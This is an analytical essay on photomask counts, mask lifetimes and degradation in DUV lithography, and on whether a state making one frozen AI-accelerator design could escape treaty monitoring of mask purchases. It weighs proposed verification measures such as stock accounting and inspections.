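# Photomask life and frozen chip designs as a way around the monitoring of mask supply

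## Photomasks and the idea of watching their supply

A photomask (also called a mask or reticle) is a patterned plate that a lithography machine shines light through, or reflects light off, to project one layer of a computer chip onto a silicon wafer. Chip factories, known as fabs, cannot print advanced chips in volume without masks, and a mask made for one chip is useless for any other, so masks are a candidate for monitoring under an international agreement on artificial intelligence. Several groups have drafted agreements that would cap or track AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models. A government that has signed such an agreement will worry about undeclared production, either in a hidden fab or in a known fab that underreports its output. Mask purchases might reveal either.

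They might also reveal very little. A state that kept using one accelerator design without changing it could buy the masks once and print from them for a long time. How much this matters depends on the engineering of masks and on how quickly an unchanged chip loses its value.

### How a mask prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. To make each layer, the fab lays down a film on the wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across in modern fabs, and coats it with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine shines light through the mask, shrinks the image fourfold in each direction and exposes one rectangle of the wafer, at most 26 by 33 mm. It then steps to the next rectangle and repeats until it has covered the wafer. A developer washes away part of the resist, an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, and the fab strips the remaining resist before starting the next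 layer. The largest accelerators have dies, or bare pieces of silicon, that nearly fill the rectangle, so one exposure often prints one layer of a single chip.

This cycle does not use up the mask. Each wafer needs new resist, but only light touches the mask in normal use. Masks do age, through cleaning and through haze (crystals or films that grow on them under light and moisture), but slowly enough that one mask serves a great many wafers.

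Mask making begins with a mask blank, a coated, unpatterned plate about 152 mm square. Designers release the data for a finished chip in a step called tape-out. The mask shop distorts the shapes to compensate for blurring by a particular machine's optics and writes them onto the blank with an electron beam. It then etches, inspects and repairs the plate, and usually covers it with a pellicle, a thin membrane held a few millimeters from the pattern so that dust settles out of focus and does not print. All the masks for one design on one manufacturing process make up a mask set. The corrections make the set specific to that process as well as to the chip, so a fab with different machines or a different resist could not simply use it.

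Two kinds of lithography matter for accelerators. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, in its advanced form, uses 193 nm light from an argon-fluoride laser, and "immersion" tools put water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm. A standard rule gives the finest pattern a single exposure can print:

half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

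Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 for one exposure. Immersion DUV tools have an aperture of 1.35 and a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nm in one exposure. The common EUV tools have an aperture of 0.33 and a minimum of about 10 nm. To print finer lines with DUV, a fab must use multiple patterning, printing one layer in several exposures, usually with several masks. A DUV mask set is therefore larger than an EUV set for a chip with similarly fine features.

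DUV and EUV masks are also built differently. A DUV mask is a plate of very pure glass (fused silica) with an opaque or partly opaque film on it, and light passes through the plate. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror in a near-vacuum. It has about forty pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers on a glass that barely expands with heat, with a patterned absorber on top. The mirror absorbs about a third of the light that falls on it. EUV pellicles are harder to make because the light crosses the membrane twice and heats it each time. Fabs ran much of their early EUV production without pellicles.

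A state without EUV machines can still make accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* says that immersion DUV machines can make chips at the 7-nanometer node, which US export controls cover, and that China depends on these machines for all its advanced AI chips. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) likewise treats China's access to older lithography tools as more serious than its reported prototype of an EUV machine. A verifier monitoring masks therefore has to pay at least as much attention to DUV masks as to EUV masks.

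### Who makes masks

Large chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel run their own mask shops, known as captive shops. Independent firms such as Photronics in the United States and Dai Nippon Printing in Japan sell masks on the open market.

Watching purchases works less well for captive mask shops. A sale by an independent shop leaves an order, an invoice and a shipment, but a captive shop makes the mask close to the fab that will use it, and no sale takes place. Captive shops do buy blanks, pellicles, and machines for writing and inspecting masks. Only a few companies supply the most advanced blanks, which helps a verifier, but a blank has no design on it yet, so the same one could be used to make a mask for an accelerator or a phone processor.

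### What the published proposals would watch

The most explicit discussion of a fab's purchases is in Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker describes, as an illustration rather than a recommendation, how states could verify a complete account of cutting-edge AI chips with methods taken mostly from nuclear inspection. The measures for detecting under-reported output from declared machines are instruments on the machines or their power supply, monitoring of the fab's procurement for undeclared "chip manufacturing materials", and exits where inspectors look for chips leaving unannounced. For undeclared fabs, Baker lists satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of what fab suppliers sell, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site to settle a doubt.

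Monitoring procurement has a precedent. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, as Baker recounts, Iran had to notify the UN Security Council of a wide range of nuclear-related dealings abroad, including equipment imports, and get approval for them. Still, Baker does not depend heavily on monitoring purchases. The combination of measures that Baker thinks could catch at least 90% of attempted violations relies on the instruments to expose under-reported output. Monitoring materials is an extra layer, and Baker does not name the materials.

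Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further up the supply chain. Under their proposal, key production facilities would register with a central verifier, and firms would document every transfer of components. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track the major parts of the chain, from raw materials to EUV machines and clean-room components. They rate this tracking as only moderately feasible, estimate that it would take one to three years to develop, and doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Their fab inspections would include inventory audits.

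*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would halt AI chip production at any facility inspectors cannot track. Its monitoring article covers fabs and "key inputs to chip production". In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory chips beside an accelerator's processor), the fabrication of logic dies (the processors themselves), later packaging, testing and assembly, and inputs such as EUV machines. Their definition of chip manufacturing equipment names tools for lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging, and leaves a fuller list to an unwritten annex.

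Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would restrict critical equipment, such as EUV machines, and material inputs, such as silicon wafers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that verifiers work with the companies that sell chip design software and with foundries (fabs that make chips for other firms), which supply design kits for their own processes. His proposal comes closest to monitoring something that a chipmaker needs once per design. But it is meant to stop research into better AI chips, which a state that keeps making an old chip does not do.

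No published proposal appears to name photomasks as an input to monitor. Baker's "materials" could include them, and so could the annex to the draft treaty, but neither text names them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) weakly supports this. It sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories, and its table of measures on newly made chips includes export controls on fab equipment, fab inspections and production tracking, but nothing on masks or any other materials. The support is weak because the paper merges similar measures and one of its eight sources lists up to a hundred, so a mention of masks could have been lost.

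Nobody seems to have defended watching masks in print, so the case for it here is a reconstruction. Scher and Thiergart worry that raw materials are not specific to AI, but a mask set for an accelerator can print only that accelerator. Mask sets are also ordered months before the first chips are finished. And Scher and colleagues treat manufacturing equipment more strictly than chips because equipment yields chips for many years. If a mask set does the same, it belongs with the equipment, and under their draft each transfer would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China.

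I don't think this case is silly, but it has a hole in it, which comes from how often a fab needs to buy.

### Inputs per design and inputs per wafer

A fab uses resist, process gases and blank silicon wafers (a different thing from mask blanks) in proportion to what it prints. Twice the output takes about twice the resist. Masks follow another rule. If a set has M masks, the fab starts D new designs a year, prints W wafers a year, and each mask lasts for L wafers, then roughly

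masks bought per year = M × (D + W / L)

The formula leaves out spare copies and the copies a fab needs to run several machines at once, and it counts every revision as a whole new set, though a revision often changes only some of the masks. It is still accurate enough to show the problem. For a company that constantly brings out new chips, D accounts for a steady stream of orders. For a frozen design, meaning a chip design kept unchanged for years together with its masks and process, D is zero. That leaves only replacement orders, which may not appear for years if L is large or if the state bought spare sets at the outset.

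| Input | When buyers need more | Under a frozen design |
|---|---|---|
| Mask sets | A new or revised design; a worn mask | Replacements only |
| Resist, gases, blank wafers | Every wafer | Purchases continue |
| High-bandwidth memory | Every accelerator | Purchases continue |
| Lithography machines | More capacity | Purchases can stop, apart from parts and service |

Watching resist and wafers instead would track volume, but Scher and Thiergart point out that every other chip uses them too. A few thousand wafers of accelerators can go unnoticed in the consumption of a country that makes millions of wafers of ordinary chips. Memory is a better prospect because accelerators use so much of it, and Scher and colleagues put it on their starting list.

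Under-reporting at a known fab is harder to detect through mask purchases than a hidden fab is. The known fab owns its mask set legitimately, has declared it, and can use the same masks to make extra wafers. The only trace in the purchase record is that some masks need replacing a little sooner than the declared output would explain. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspections to confirm that fabs make only authorized designs, but a fab that over-produces an authorized design would pass that check.

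### The argument in five premises

For a frozen design to defeat the monitoring of mask supply, five things have to be true:

1. One design needs few masks, so that a state can acquire a full set, with spares, in an order that does not stand out.
2. Masks last long, measured in wafers printed before a mask must be replaced and in years on the shelf.
3. The design can stay fixed. The fab does not have to keep changing its masks to cure defects, raise its yield of working chips or follow changes in its own process.
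4. The fixed chip stays useful, so that an accelerator several years old is still worth making in quantity.
5. The stock and its upkeep go unseen. Nobody counts the masks the fab already holds, or notices the cleaning, inspection and new pellicles that keep them usable.

Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and they affect one another. If masks wear out faster than assumed, the state needs more copies, and a larger stock is harder to hide. If the fab needs two years of revisions before its yield is good, the freeze starts two years late, and a verifier could find the mask orders placed in the meantime. If the chip loses its value in three years, a ten-year supply of masks has no use after that.

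The fifth premise also depends on which method the verifier chooses. Flow monitoring, which means watching purchases and shipments as they happen, detects nothing when there are no purchases. Stock accounting, which means declaring, tagging and checking the items a fab already holds, works without new purchases. Scher and Thiergart mention inventory audits, a form of stock accounting, in passing but do not apply them to masks. Stock accounting works only at sites that inspectors know about, so the premise is strongest for a hidden fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a hidden fab for frontier AI chips today.

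## Counting the masks one chip design needs

An accelerator's processor die needs roughly 80 to 90 masks if it is made on a 7 nm-class process without EUV. (Names like "7 nm" refer to a process generation and no longer match any dimension on the chip.) Chipmakers rarely disclose exact counts, and most public estimates go back to one chart that TSMC showed at a 2019 conference. The chart gave the mask counts of TSMC's processes only as multiples of the count at 16 nm.

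WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* assumes 60 masks at 16 nm and scales up using the heights of the bars in a chart. That gives 87 masks for N7, TSMC's first 7 nm process, which uses only DUV, 81 for the 5 nm process, N5, which uses EUV, and 115 for a hypothetical N5 without EUV. The trade site SemiWiki got lower counts from the same chart, 78 for N7 and 70 for N5. Most of the difference comes from the starting point, since SemiWiki's figures imply about 54 masks at 16 nm. Cadence, which sells chip design software, estimated from the bars by eye that N5 needs around 75 masks, and over 100 without EUV.

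Two other sources do not depend on the chart. In *EUV Mask Technology and Economics*, Bryan Kasprowicz of the mask maker Photronics gave 52 masks for a typical 28 nm design, 66 at 14 nm and more than 80 at 7 nm without EUV, though the last figure was an early projection. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*, ten mask makers reported on their own work in 2016 and 2017. Their sets averaged 76 masks for processes from 7 nm up to just under 11 nm, a range that includes the simpler 10 nm sets. The calculations below use 85 masks for a DUV-only 7 nm set, which fits all of this evidence reasonably well.

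| Process | EUV masks | Total, WikiChip | Total, SemiWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | None | 60 | About 54 (implied) |
| 7 nm, DUV only (N7) | None | 87 | 78 |
| 7 nm, some EUV (N7+) | 4 to 5 | About 78 | No estimate |
| 5 nm with EUV (N5) | 11 to 15 | 81 | 70 |
| 5 nm, imagined without EUV | None | 115 | About 103 (implied) |

### How patterning changes the count

Multiple patterning adds masks in two ways. In the simplest version, a fab prints and etches half of the lines, then prints and etches the other half in the gaps, which takes two masks for one layer. In self-aligned patterning, the fab prints a sparse set of temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines, leaving two walls of film for every printed line. Repeating the coating and removal on those walls gives four. One mask is then enough for the lines, but it can only make long parallel ones, so the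 fab needs more masks to cut them into useful segments. According to a later SemiWiki article on DUV patterning, Chinese groups were considering six masks for a single layer at 5 nm.

An EUV machine can often print the same layer in one exposure. TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses more EUV than N7+, needs only one mask for layers that took two to four, according to WikiChip's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update*. TSMC's conference paper on N5 said that each EUV layer replaced at least four immersion layers, while the speaker who presented it said three. Either ratio fits the chart. If N5 has 12 EUV masks, the middle of WikiChip's range, the drop from 115 masks to 81 means that each EUV mask replaced almost four immersion masks. With SemiWiki's 15 EUV masks and lower totals, each replaced a little over three.

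Even so, most masks in an EUV set are DUV masks. They make up about 70 of the 81 masks that WikiChip gives for N5, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that DUV machines still do most of the patterning steps at 3 nm. A verifier who tracked only EUV masks would miss most of the set even in a state that has EUV machines.

For a state without EUV machines, the process that matters most is probably N+3, the newest 7 nm-class process of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, cut open a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 and measured the line spacing in each layer. The transistor fins and the lowest wiring level, with lines about 32 nm apart, match quadruple patterning. The next two wiring levels, at 38 and 40 nm, match double patterning. From the fifth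 wiring level up, the lines are at least 80 nm apart, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. Old machines could print the top two levels, where the spacing is about 2 and 5 micrometers.

N+3 uses quadruple patterning on a wiring level where TSMC's comparable process uses double patterning, so its mask set is probably larger than 85. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents the complete set, so a verifier could buy the report to get the count instead of estimating it.

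### Demanding and easy masks

Fewer than half of the masks in a 7 nm set seem to be hard to make. Tom's Hardware reports that 7 nm takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, against nine with EUV. Those numbers are too low to be whole mask sets, so they probably cover only the fine layers that EUV could take over. If so, about 34 of the 85 masks are hard to make and about 50 are easy, including those for the upper wiring levels and those that mark out which areas of silicon to dope. Older cost models used a similar proportion. *Cost-driven mask strategies considering parametric yield, defectivity, and production volume* (Jeong, Kahng and Progler, 2011) assumed 33 masks for a 45 nm chip, of which 11 were "very critical".

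The split matters for monitoring because many more mask shops can make the easy masks, using older equipment and more ordinary blanks. A verifier that watches only the advanced blanks and the shops that can write on them may see 30 to 40 of the plates in an accelerator's mask set.

The price of a mask set also depends on this split. In Kasprowicz's cost model, an EUV mask costs $500,000, an immersion DUV mask $165,000 and a mask for older DUV machines $65,000. An 85-mask set would then cost between $9 million, if only the 34 demanding masks are for immersion machines, and $14 million, if all 85 are. One immersion machine costs $70 million in the same model, so the price of a second or third set of masks won't hold back a state that can afford the machines.

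### Why a fab holds copies

A fab can run with one copy of each mask, and some do. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how a large GlobalFoundries fab in New York began printing from two copies of the same mask. It gives three reasons for having duplicates: a mask can suffer catastrophic damage, it may have to leave the fab for cleaning or repair, and two copies let the fab process two batches of wafers on different machines at once, which it needs for high volumes. The fab's software assigns each copy to a different half of the lithography machines, because otherwise both copies sometimes ended up at the same machine, where the second was useless.

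Volume alone would rarely force a fab to hold a second copy of a mask. Kasprowicz assumes that an immersion machine exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. A fab printing 20,000 wafers a month would then need each mask for about 90 of the month's 720 hours. Batches arrive unevenly and masks have to travel between machines, but the margin is large. For a small hidden fab, the stronger reason to keep a spare is that losing the only copy of one mask stops production of the whole chip until a mask shop can replace it. The mask makers in Semiconductor Engineering's survey reported an average of nearly 12 days to make a mask for 10 nm and 7 nm processes. A hidden fab might wait much longer because it has to avoid attention.

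Two copies of everything is therefore a sensible minimum, and it comes to 170 masks for an 85-mask set.

### Memory and the interposer

An accelerator contains more than one die. If it combines two copies of the same processor die, one mask set serves both, but a separate die for input and output needs its own set. Most accelerators also carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an interposer, a thin slab of silicon or plastic with fine wiring that joins the memory to the processor. In 2020, WikiChip reported that TSMC's interposer was twice the largest area one exposure can print, and that TSMC planned to extend it to three times that area, with room for up to eight memory stacks.

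Public mask counts for these parts are hard to find, so the count here is a rough guess. A silicon interposer has only a few wiring layers, all coarse compared with a processor's, and might take 10 to 20 masks, including extra ones where the fab has to join neighboring exposures. A logic fab could make it on older machines, or a packaging company could supply it.

A memory stack contains several identical memory dies on top of a base die, so it needs two mask sets, one of which probably has several dozen masks. A logic fab would not normally own either set, because memory makers use a separate process, with tiny capacitors that a logic fab has no equipment to build. Huawei designs its own processors, but it bought memory from Samsung and the Chinese memory maker CXMT for the phone chip that STEEL Team and colleagues took apart. A hidden logic fab would have to get finished memory stacks from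 somewhere else, several for each accelerator. The memory maker keeps the masks for those stacks and prints from them for every customer, so no one could learn anything about a particular accelerator from them.

Adding an interposer to the processor brings the total to roughly 95 to 105 masks, or about 200 with a full duplicate set.

### The formula

The earlier formula for yearly purchases left out spare copies. A count that includes them goes layer by layer:

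masks needed = the larger of (copies held at once) and (wafers per month × months ÷ wafer life, rounded up)

The total is the sum over all the layers. Each exposure of a multiply patterned layer counts separately because it has its own mask. Wafer life, the L of the earlier formula, is the number of wafers one mask can print, and it can differ from layer to layer. Ezequiel Russell, who directs mask technology at the memory maker Micron, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* that EUV masks have shorter lives and make replacement a recurring cost.

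The formula takes the larger of the two terms because the spare copies also print wafers. A fab that holds two copies and wears out the equivalent of one and a half in five years needs two, not three and a half. The result is a little too low in practice because the formula leaves out breakage, revisions and test masks, and assumes the fab runs its last copy to the end of its life without a backup.

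### One design against two hundred

Suppose two fabs each print 20,000 wafers a month for a year, or 240,000 wafers each. One makes a single accelerator. The other is a foundry that makes 200 different chips in equal amounts, or 1,200 wafers of each. That is close to real foundry work. According to its *Company Profile*, TSMC made 12,682 products in 2025 with a capacity of just over 17 million wafers (counting smaller wafers by area), or about 1,340 wafers per product.

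Every design has 85 masks. The one-design fab holds at least two copies of each, while the foundry, which runs small batches, holds one. The later estimates of wafer life will determine which row of this table applies, so the table covers a wide range.

| Wafer life of every mask | One design: copies per layer | One design: masks | 200 designs: masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 240 | 20,400 | 34,000 |
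| 10,000 | 24 | 2,040 | 17,000 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 425 | 17,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 255 | 17,000 |
| 240,000 or more | 2 | 170 | 17,000 |

If each mask lasts for 50,000 wafers, the foundry needs 40 times as many masks as the one-design fab to make the same number of wafers. If the foundry doubled its output of every chip, it would still need 17,000 masks, because none would be close to wearing out. If it doubled the number of designs instead, it would need 34,000. Output determines the number of masks only at the one-design fab, where the number is small. Doubling production there to 480,000 wafers would raise it from 425 masks to 850.

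If masks lasted only 1,000 wafers, as in the first row, a one-design fab would buy them almost as fast as a busy foundry, and watching mask purchases would work well. That lifetime comes from Jeong and colleagues, who assumed it rather than measured it when counting how many mask sets a product would need.

The gap also narrows over time. If each mask lasts 50,000 wafers, the one-design fab needs 1,700 masks over four years, while a foundry that never changed any of its 200 chips would need 17,000. Real foundries do change their chips, and replacing a quarter of them each year would add 4,250 masks annually.

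A verifier looking for an accelerator's mask set would have to search among a very large number of masks. Eleven mask makers reported 599,536 masks in a 2019 survey that Semiconductor Engineering summarized, and a double set of 170 would be about three in every ten thousand of those. This comparison makes the set look somewhat harder to find than it is, because the largest volumes in the surveys were at 28 nm and above, where nobody makes leading accelerators, and a verifier could ignore most of those masks. The same makers reported only 2,789 EUV masks, so two copies of the dozen in a 5 nm set would have been nearly 1% of those. That share would be smaller today because EUV output has grown a great deal since then.

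## Estimating the life of a deep-ultraviolet mask

The number of masks that a one-design fab needs depends on how many wafers each mask can print. For the demanding layers of a DUV mask set, the evidence suggests that a mask lasts for roughly 30,000 to 300,000 wafers, and 100,000 is a fair single guess. The range is wide because mask life depends heavily on how dry the fab keeps the air around the mask, and because fabs rarely publish their wafer counts.

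Light drives most of the processes that age a mask, so engineers measure a mask's age as a dose, the energy that has fallen on each square centimeter of it. A verifier has to convert that dose to a number of wafers. The IBM patent *Techniques for reducing degradation and/or modifying feature size of photomasks* (Bartlau, Faure and Wagner, 2013) equates 100,000 wafers with about 50 kJ/cm², or 0.5 J/cm² per wafer. The much older *Pellicle for ArF excimer laser photolithography* (Sakurai, Shirasaki and colleagues, 1999) equates 480,000 wafers with 70 kJ/cm², or only 0.15 J/cm² per wafer.

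A rough calculation gives a figure between the two. The mask pattern has 16 times the area of its image on the wafer, so if the resist needs a typical 30 mJ/cm², the mask receives about a sixteenth of that in each exposure. The hundred exposures needed to cover a wafer add up to 0.19 J/cm², plus the extra light needed to make up for losses in the mask and lens. The estimates below use 0.15 to 0.5 J/cm² per wafer.

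### Ammonium sulfate haze

Most haze on 193 nm masks is ammonium sulfate, a salt that forms there from ammonia, sulfur compounds and moisture. *Haze control* (Solid State Technology, 2004), by engineers at the mask maker DuPont Photomasks, reports it on the glass side of customers' masks after less than 1 kJ of exposure. If that figure is per square centimeter, the masks had printed fewer than about 7,000 wafers.

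To find the source of haze, researchers exposed masks to a 193 nm laser in a chamber with controlled air. A mask with ordinary cleaning residue grew haze even when the air held no detectable sulfates or amines (compounds related to ammonia). When they directed contaminated air over only the edges of a cleaner mask, haze grew there. Either cleaning residue or contaminated air is therefore enough to cause haze, though Wu (2012), a master's thesis on cleaning methods, notes that researchers regard residue as the main source.

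Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier (2010) explain how the salt becomes a defect. All three are engineers at Entegris, which sells mask storage equipment. Ammonium and sulfate ions on the surface do no harm until they move together and form crystals. Moisture speeds this up. Light at 193 nm also triggers crystal growth once the dose passes a threshold, which falls as contamination rises, but nobody had established the mechanism. After enough exposure, the crystals keep growing in the dark.

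A crystal on the patterned side of the mask blocks light at one spot. The machine prints the same rectangle all over the wafer, so the flaw appears at the same place in every rectangle. If the rectangle holds ten small chips, the flaw ruins one chip in ten. An accelerator die nearly fills the rectangle, so one crystal can spoil every chip printed until somebody notices, unless it falls in a processor core that the maker can switch off. Haze on the glass side is out of focus and at first only dims the image.

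Kishkovich and colleagues also give the most useful public wafer counts. They report that, with dry storage, some memory fabs printed 200,000 to 300,000 wafers, and logic fabs over 50,000, without haze on the patterned side of the mask. In some cases, they say, the number of wafers printed between cleans rose almost a hundredfold. This implies that the worst masks had previously lasted a few thousand wafers between cleans, which fits what DuPont's engineers saw.

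These numbers are somewhat suspect because Entegris was selling the remedy and its engineers said they could not discuss exact figures. But they describe masks that had not yet hazed, so if they are accurate, they are minimums. The logic figure may be lower only because logic fabs change products more often and retire masks sooner. A fab making one frozen accelerator design would use its masks the way a memory fab does.

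Entegris' *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention*, another vendor document, describes a trial of a new mask storage system at Inotera, a Taiwanese memory maker. Frequent cleaning was taking masks out of production and shortening their lives, and Inotera had sometimes bought duplicate sets to keep up. The trial's goal was to reach 20,000 wafers before a mask's first clean. Inotera raised the goal to 70,000 wafers during the trial, and then chose the system for all the phase-shift masks in its next fab.

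Independent evidence is stronger on what shortens a mask's life than on how many wafers a mask can expose. *Photomask lifetime issues in ArF lithography* (Eschbach, Coon and colleagues at Intel, 2005) combines outgassing tests with 193 nm exposure to rank the sources of contamination under the pellicle. It examines storage materials, vapors from the pellicle itself and fab air, and concludes that a mask's surroundings can affect the life of the pellicle membrane as well as the growth of haze. This supports the claim that storage matters, but it can't confirm a mask life of either 50,000 or 300,000 wafers.

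Shrinking chip features used to make haze a problem sooner, but this trend has mostly stopped for DUV masks. Kishkovich and colleagues estimated that haze would reach a printable size eight times faster on a mask for the 32 nm generation than on one for 65 nm, because a crystal half as wide has an eighth of the volume. At 7 nm, multiple patterning divides a fine layer among several masks, and none of them prints lines much finer than the 36 nm limit of a single immersion exposure. The smallest crystal that matters has probably not shrunk much since 2010, although fabs now have tighter tolerances for line width.

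### Dry storage and time on the shelf

Haze also depends on how long a mask is stored. Fabs keep each mask in a pod, a sealed plastic box, but the seal around the door leaks. Kishkovich and colleagues measured sulfur dioxide entering at a rate equivalent to 5 cubic centimeters of fab air a minute. They calculated that, with 0.3 parts per billion of sulfur dioxide in that air, about 1,000 hours (some 40 days) of unprotected storage would let in enough to reach the haze threshold, even on a mask that started out perfectly clean.

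In 1,000 hours the leak amounts to 300 liters of air, and the sulfur dioxide in it could form about a third of a microgram of sulfate on a plate that weighs around 300 grams.

This affects a slow fab more than a fast one. In 40 days, a fab running at 20,000 wafers a month prints about 27,000, while one running at 2,000 a month prints fewer than 3,000. If both stored their masks badly, the small fab would have to clean them about ten times as often per wafer. A verifier who uses wafer counts from large fabs should therefore treat them as overestimates for a small hidden fab, unless its storage is good.

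Good storage means a constant flow of very dry, filtered air through the pod. The flow takes about 10 hours to dry the pod and longer to dry the gap under the pellicle, since the plastic holds around a gram of water and releases it slowly. Moisture comes back much faster than it leaves, so Kishkovich and colleagues say intermittent flow does not work. Inotera also found it impractical because it tied up the storage robot. A purifier inside the pod slows the return of moisture and traps ammonia and sulfur compounds while the mask travels to the machine. The engineers wanted pods that could keep long-term humidity below 0.05%.

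Spare masks that have never printed a wafer are easier to keep. Kishkovich and colleagues cite experiments in which masks that had received no ultraviolet light did not develop haze in the dark. They themselves saw haze form without light, but only at much higher levels of contamination. A clean spare in dry storage should therefore last for years, while a used mask can keep deteriorating in storage. Photronics offers to inspect masks after long storage and recertify them for use, with cleaning, repair or a new pellicle where needed, so fabs evidently do bring old masks back. No public test seems to cover a decade of storage, but none of the known chemistry sets a limit in years for a mask that stays clean, dry and dark.

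### Molybdenum haze

Many 193 nm masks carry their pattern in a film of molybdenum silicide. In an attenuated phase-shift mask, the film lets about 6% of the light through and delays it by half a wavelength. This light cancels stray light at the edges of the lines, which sharpens them. An opaque version of the film blocks nearly all the light.

A mask's film can be a source of haze. *Evaluation and countermeasures verification of haze on ArF PSM* (Kuroki, Matsui and Kojima, 2024) investigates particles of molybdenum oxide and ammonium molybdate that appear during exposure. The researchers suspected that cleaning solution dissolves molybdenum from the film and leaves some of it on the mask. In an accelerated exposure test, a large amount of haze grew on the bare glass, which supports this idea. Filtering sulfur out of the air would not prevent this haze, because the molybdenum comes from the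 mask.

Their remedy was a protective layer that keeps the solution off the film. Masks with the layer had more than four times the haze resistance of conventional masks, and their line widths changed less under exposure. The tests were accelerated, so a fab might not see a fourfold gain in wafers between cleans. Still, newer masks probably do better than masks from 2010 under the same conditions.

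Some deposits also resist ordinary cleaning. *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes a scum that grew under exposure, was mostly associated with the chrome frame around the pattern, and changed the printed line widths. The usual wet clean did not generally remove it, but combining dry and wet treatments did. A fab without the dry step would have to send such a mask out or replace it.

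### Line widths that grow under 193 nm light

The light also changes the mask's pattern. Photons at 193 nm split water vapor into reactive fragments such as hydroxyl, which oxidize the molybdenum silicide. The oxide takes up more room than the film it replaces, so the lines on the mask widen and the gaps narrow. Bartlau and colleagues say that light above about 240 nm cannot start the reaction, so it does not occur in masks for older 248 nm machines.

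To measure the effect, the IBM engineers scanned a laser over about 25 of the 121 test sites on each mask, with doses up to 100 kJ/cm², and measured isolated lines and gaps 400 nm wide. In extremely dry air, with less than one part per million of water, the widths changed little or not at all. At about 20% humidity they changed a great deal, and electron microscope images showed a new layer of oxide. Standard cleaning did not remove it, so a fab has to discard a mask that has grown too far. They fitted the growth with two equations:

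G = K × √D

K = c × Hᵃ

G is the growth in nanometers, D the dose in kJ/cm² and H the relative humidity. The constant c depends on the film, and the exponent a is usually between 0.1 and 1. Advanced masks need an average line width within 3 nm of the target, so Bartlau and colleagues allow 3 nm of growth over the life of the mask, which is 0.75 nm on the wafer because the scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold. Solving for D gives the dose at which a mask reaches this limit, and dividing that by the dose per wafer gives the mask's life in wafers.

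| Film and humidity | K | Dose for 3 nm of growth | Life in wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuated film, 20% | 1.77 | 2.9 kJ/cm² | 6,000 to 19,000 |
| Opaque film, 20% | 0.74 | 16 kJ/cm² | 33,000 to 110,000 |
| High-transmission film, 10% | About 5 | 0.36 kJ/cm² | 700 to 2,400 |
| High-transmission film, 0.004% | Under 0.1 | Over 900 kJ/cm² | Over 1.8 million |

The last row is extrapolated far beyond the tested doses, so it isn't a realistic lifetime, but it does show that drying the air can make this process negligible. The first row matters more for a fab with humid machines, where an attenuated mask might last only a week or two of heavy use.

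The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Each pulse in IBM's test carried several orders of magnitude more energy per unit area than a pulse in a real machine, and the engineers warn that this may have affected the damage. Yamazaki, Gorai and colleagues at Toppan and Shin-Etsu found instead that growth rises in a straight line with dose (*Attenuated phase-shift mask with high tolerance for 193-nm radiation damage*, 2012). If growth in IBM's attenuated film rose in a straight line to the measured value of about 18 nm at 100 kJ/cm², the mask would reach 3 nm at 17 kJ/cm² instead of 2.9, and would last six times as long.

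The tolerance matters just as much. Under the square-root law, halving the allowed growth to 1.5 nm cuts the mask's life to a quarter, and a 7 nm-class process may well need a tolerance that tight.

Better films can extend mask life. Yamazaki and colleagues adjusted the composition of the attenuated film and reduced the damage by about 40%. That would multiply the life by 1.7 if damage grows linearly with dose, or by 2.8 if it grows with the square root of dose. The mask blank maker Hoya developed a tantalum film for opaque masks. In *Advanced Binary Film for 193nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32nm Node*, Nozawa, Shishido and colleagues found that an oxide layer grew on molybdenum silicide at 30 kJ/cm² in air at 50% humidity, while tantalum showed no change. Line widths in the tantalum film barely changed up to 100 kJ/cm², the dose from exposing at least 200,000 wafers.

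Chrome films age as well. *Binary 193nm photomasks aging phenomenon study* (Dufaye, Sartelli and colleagues, 2011) examined chrome masks used in long, high-volume production at the 90 and 65 nm generations. Chromium oxide had grown on the edges of the lines, and the line widths had drifted. This changed the exposure dose the fab needed and increased the difference in width between isolated and densely packed lines on the wafer. A fab can correct a uniform drift by adjusting the dose, but no single dose corrects both isolated and dense lines once their widths have drifted apart.

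### Static discharge and other accidents

A mask is an insulating plate covered with small islands of film. If handling charges the plate, the charge can jump between two islands and melt their edges. This happens in an instant and, like damage from dropping or scratching a mask, does not depend on how many wafers the mask has printed. Static discharge is therefore a kind of accident rather than wear.

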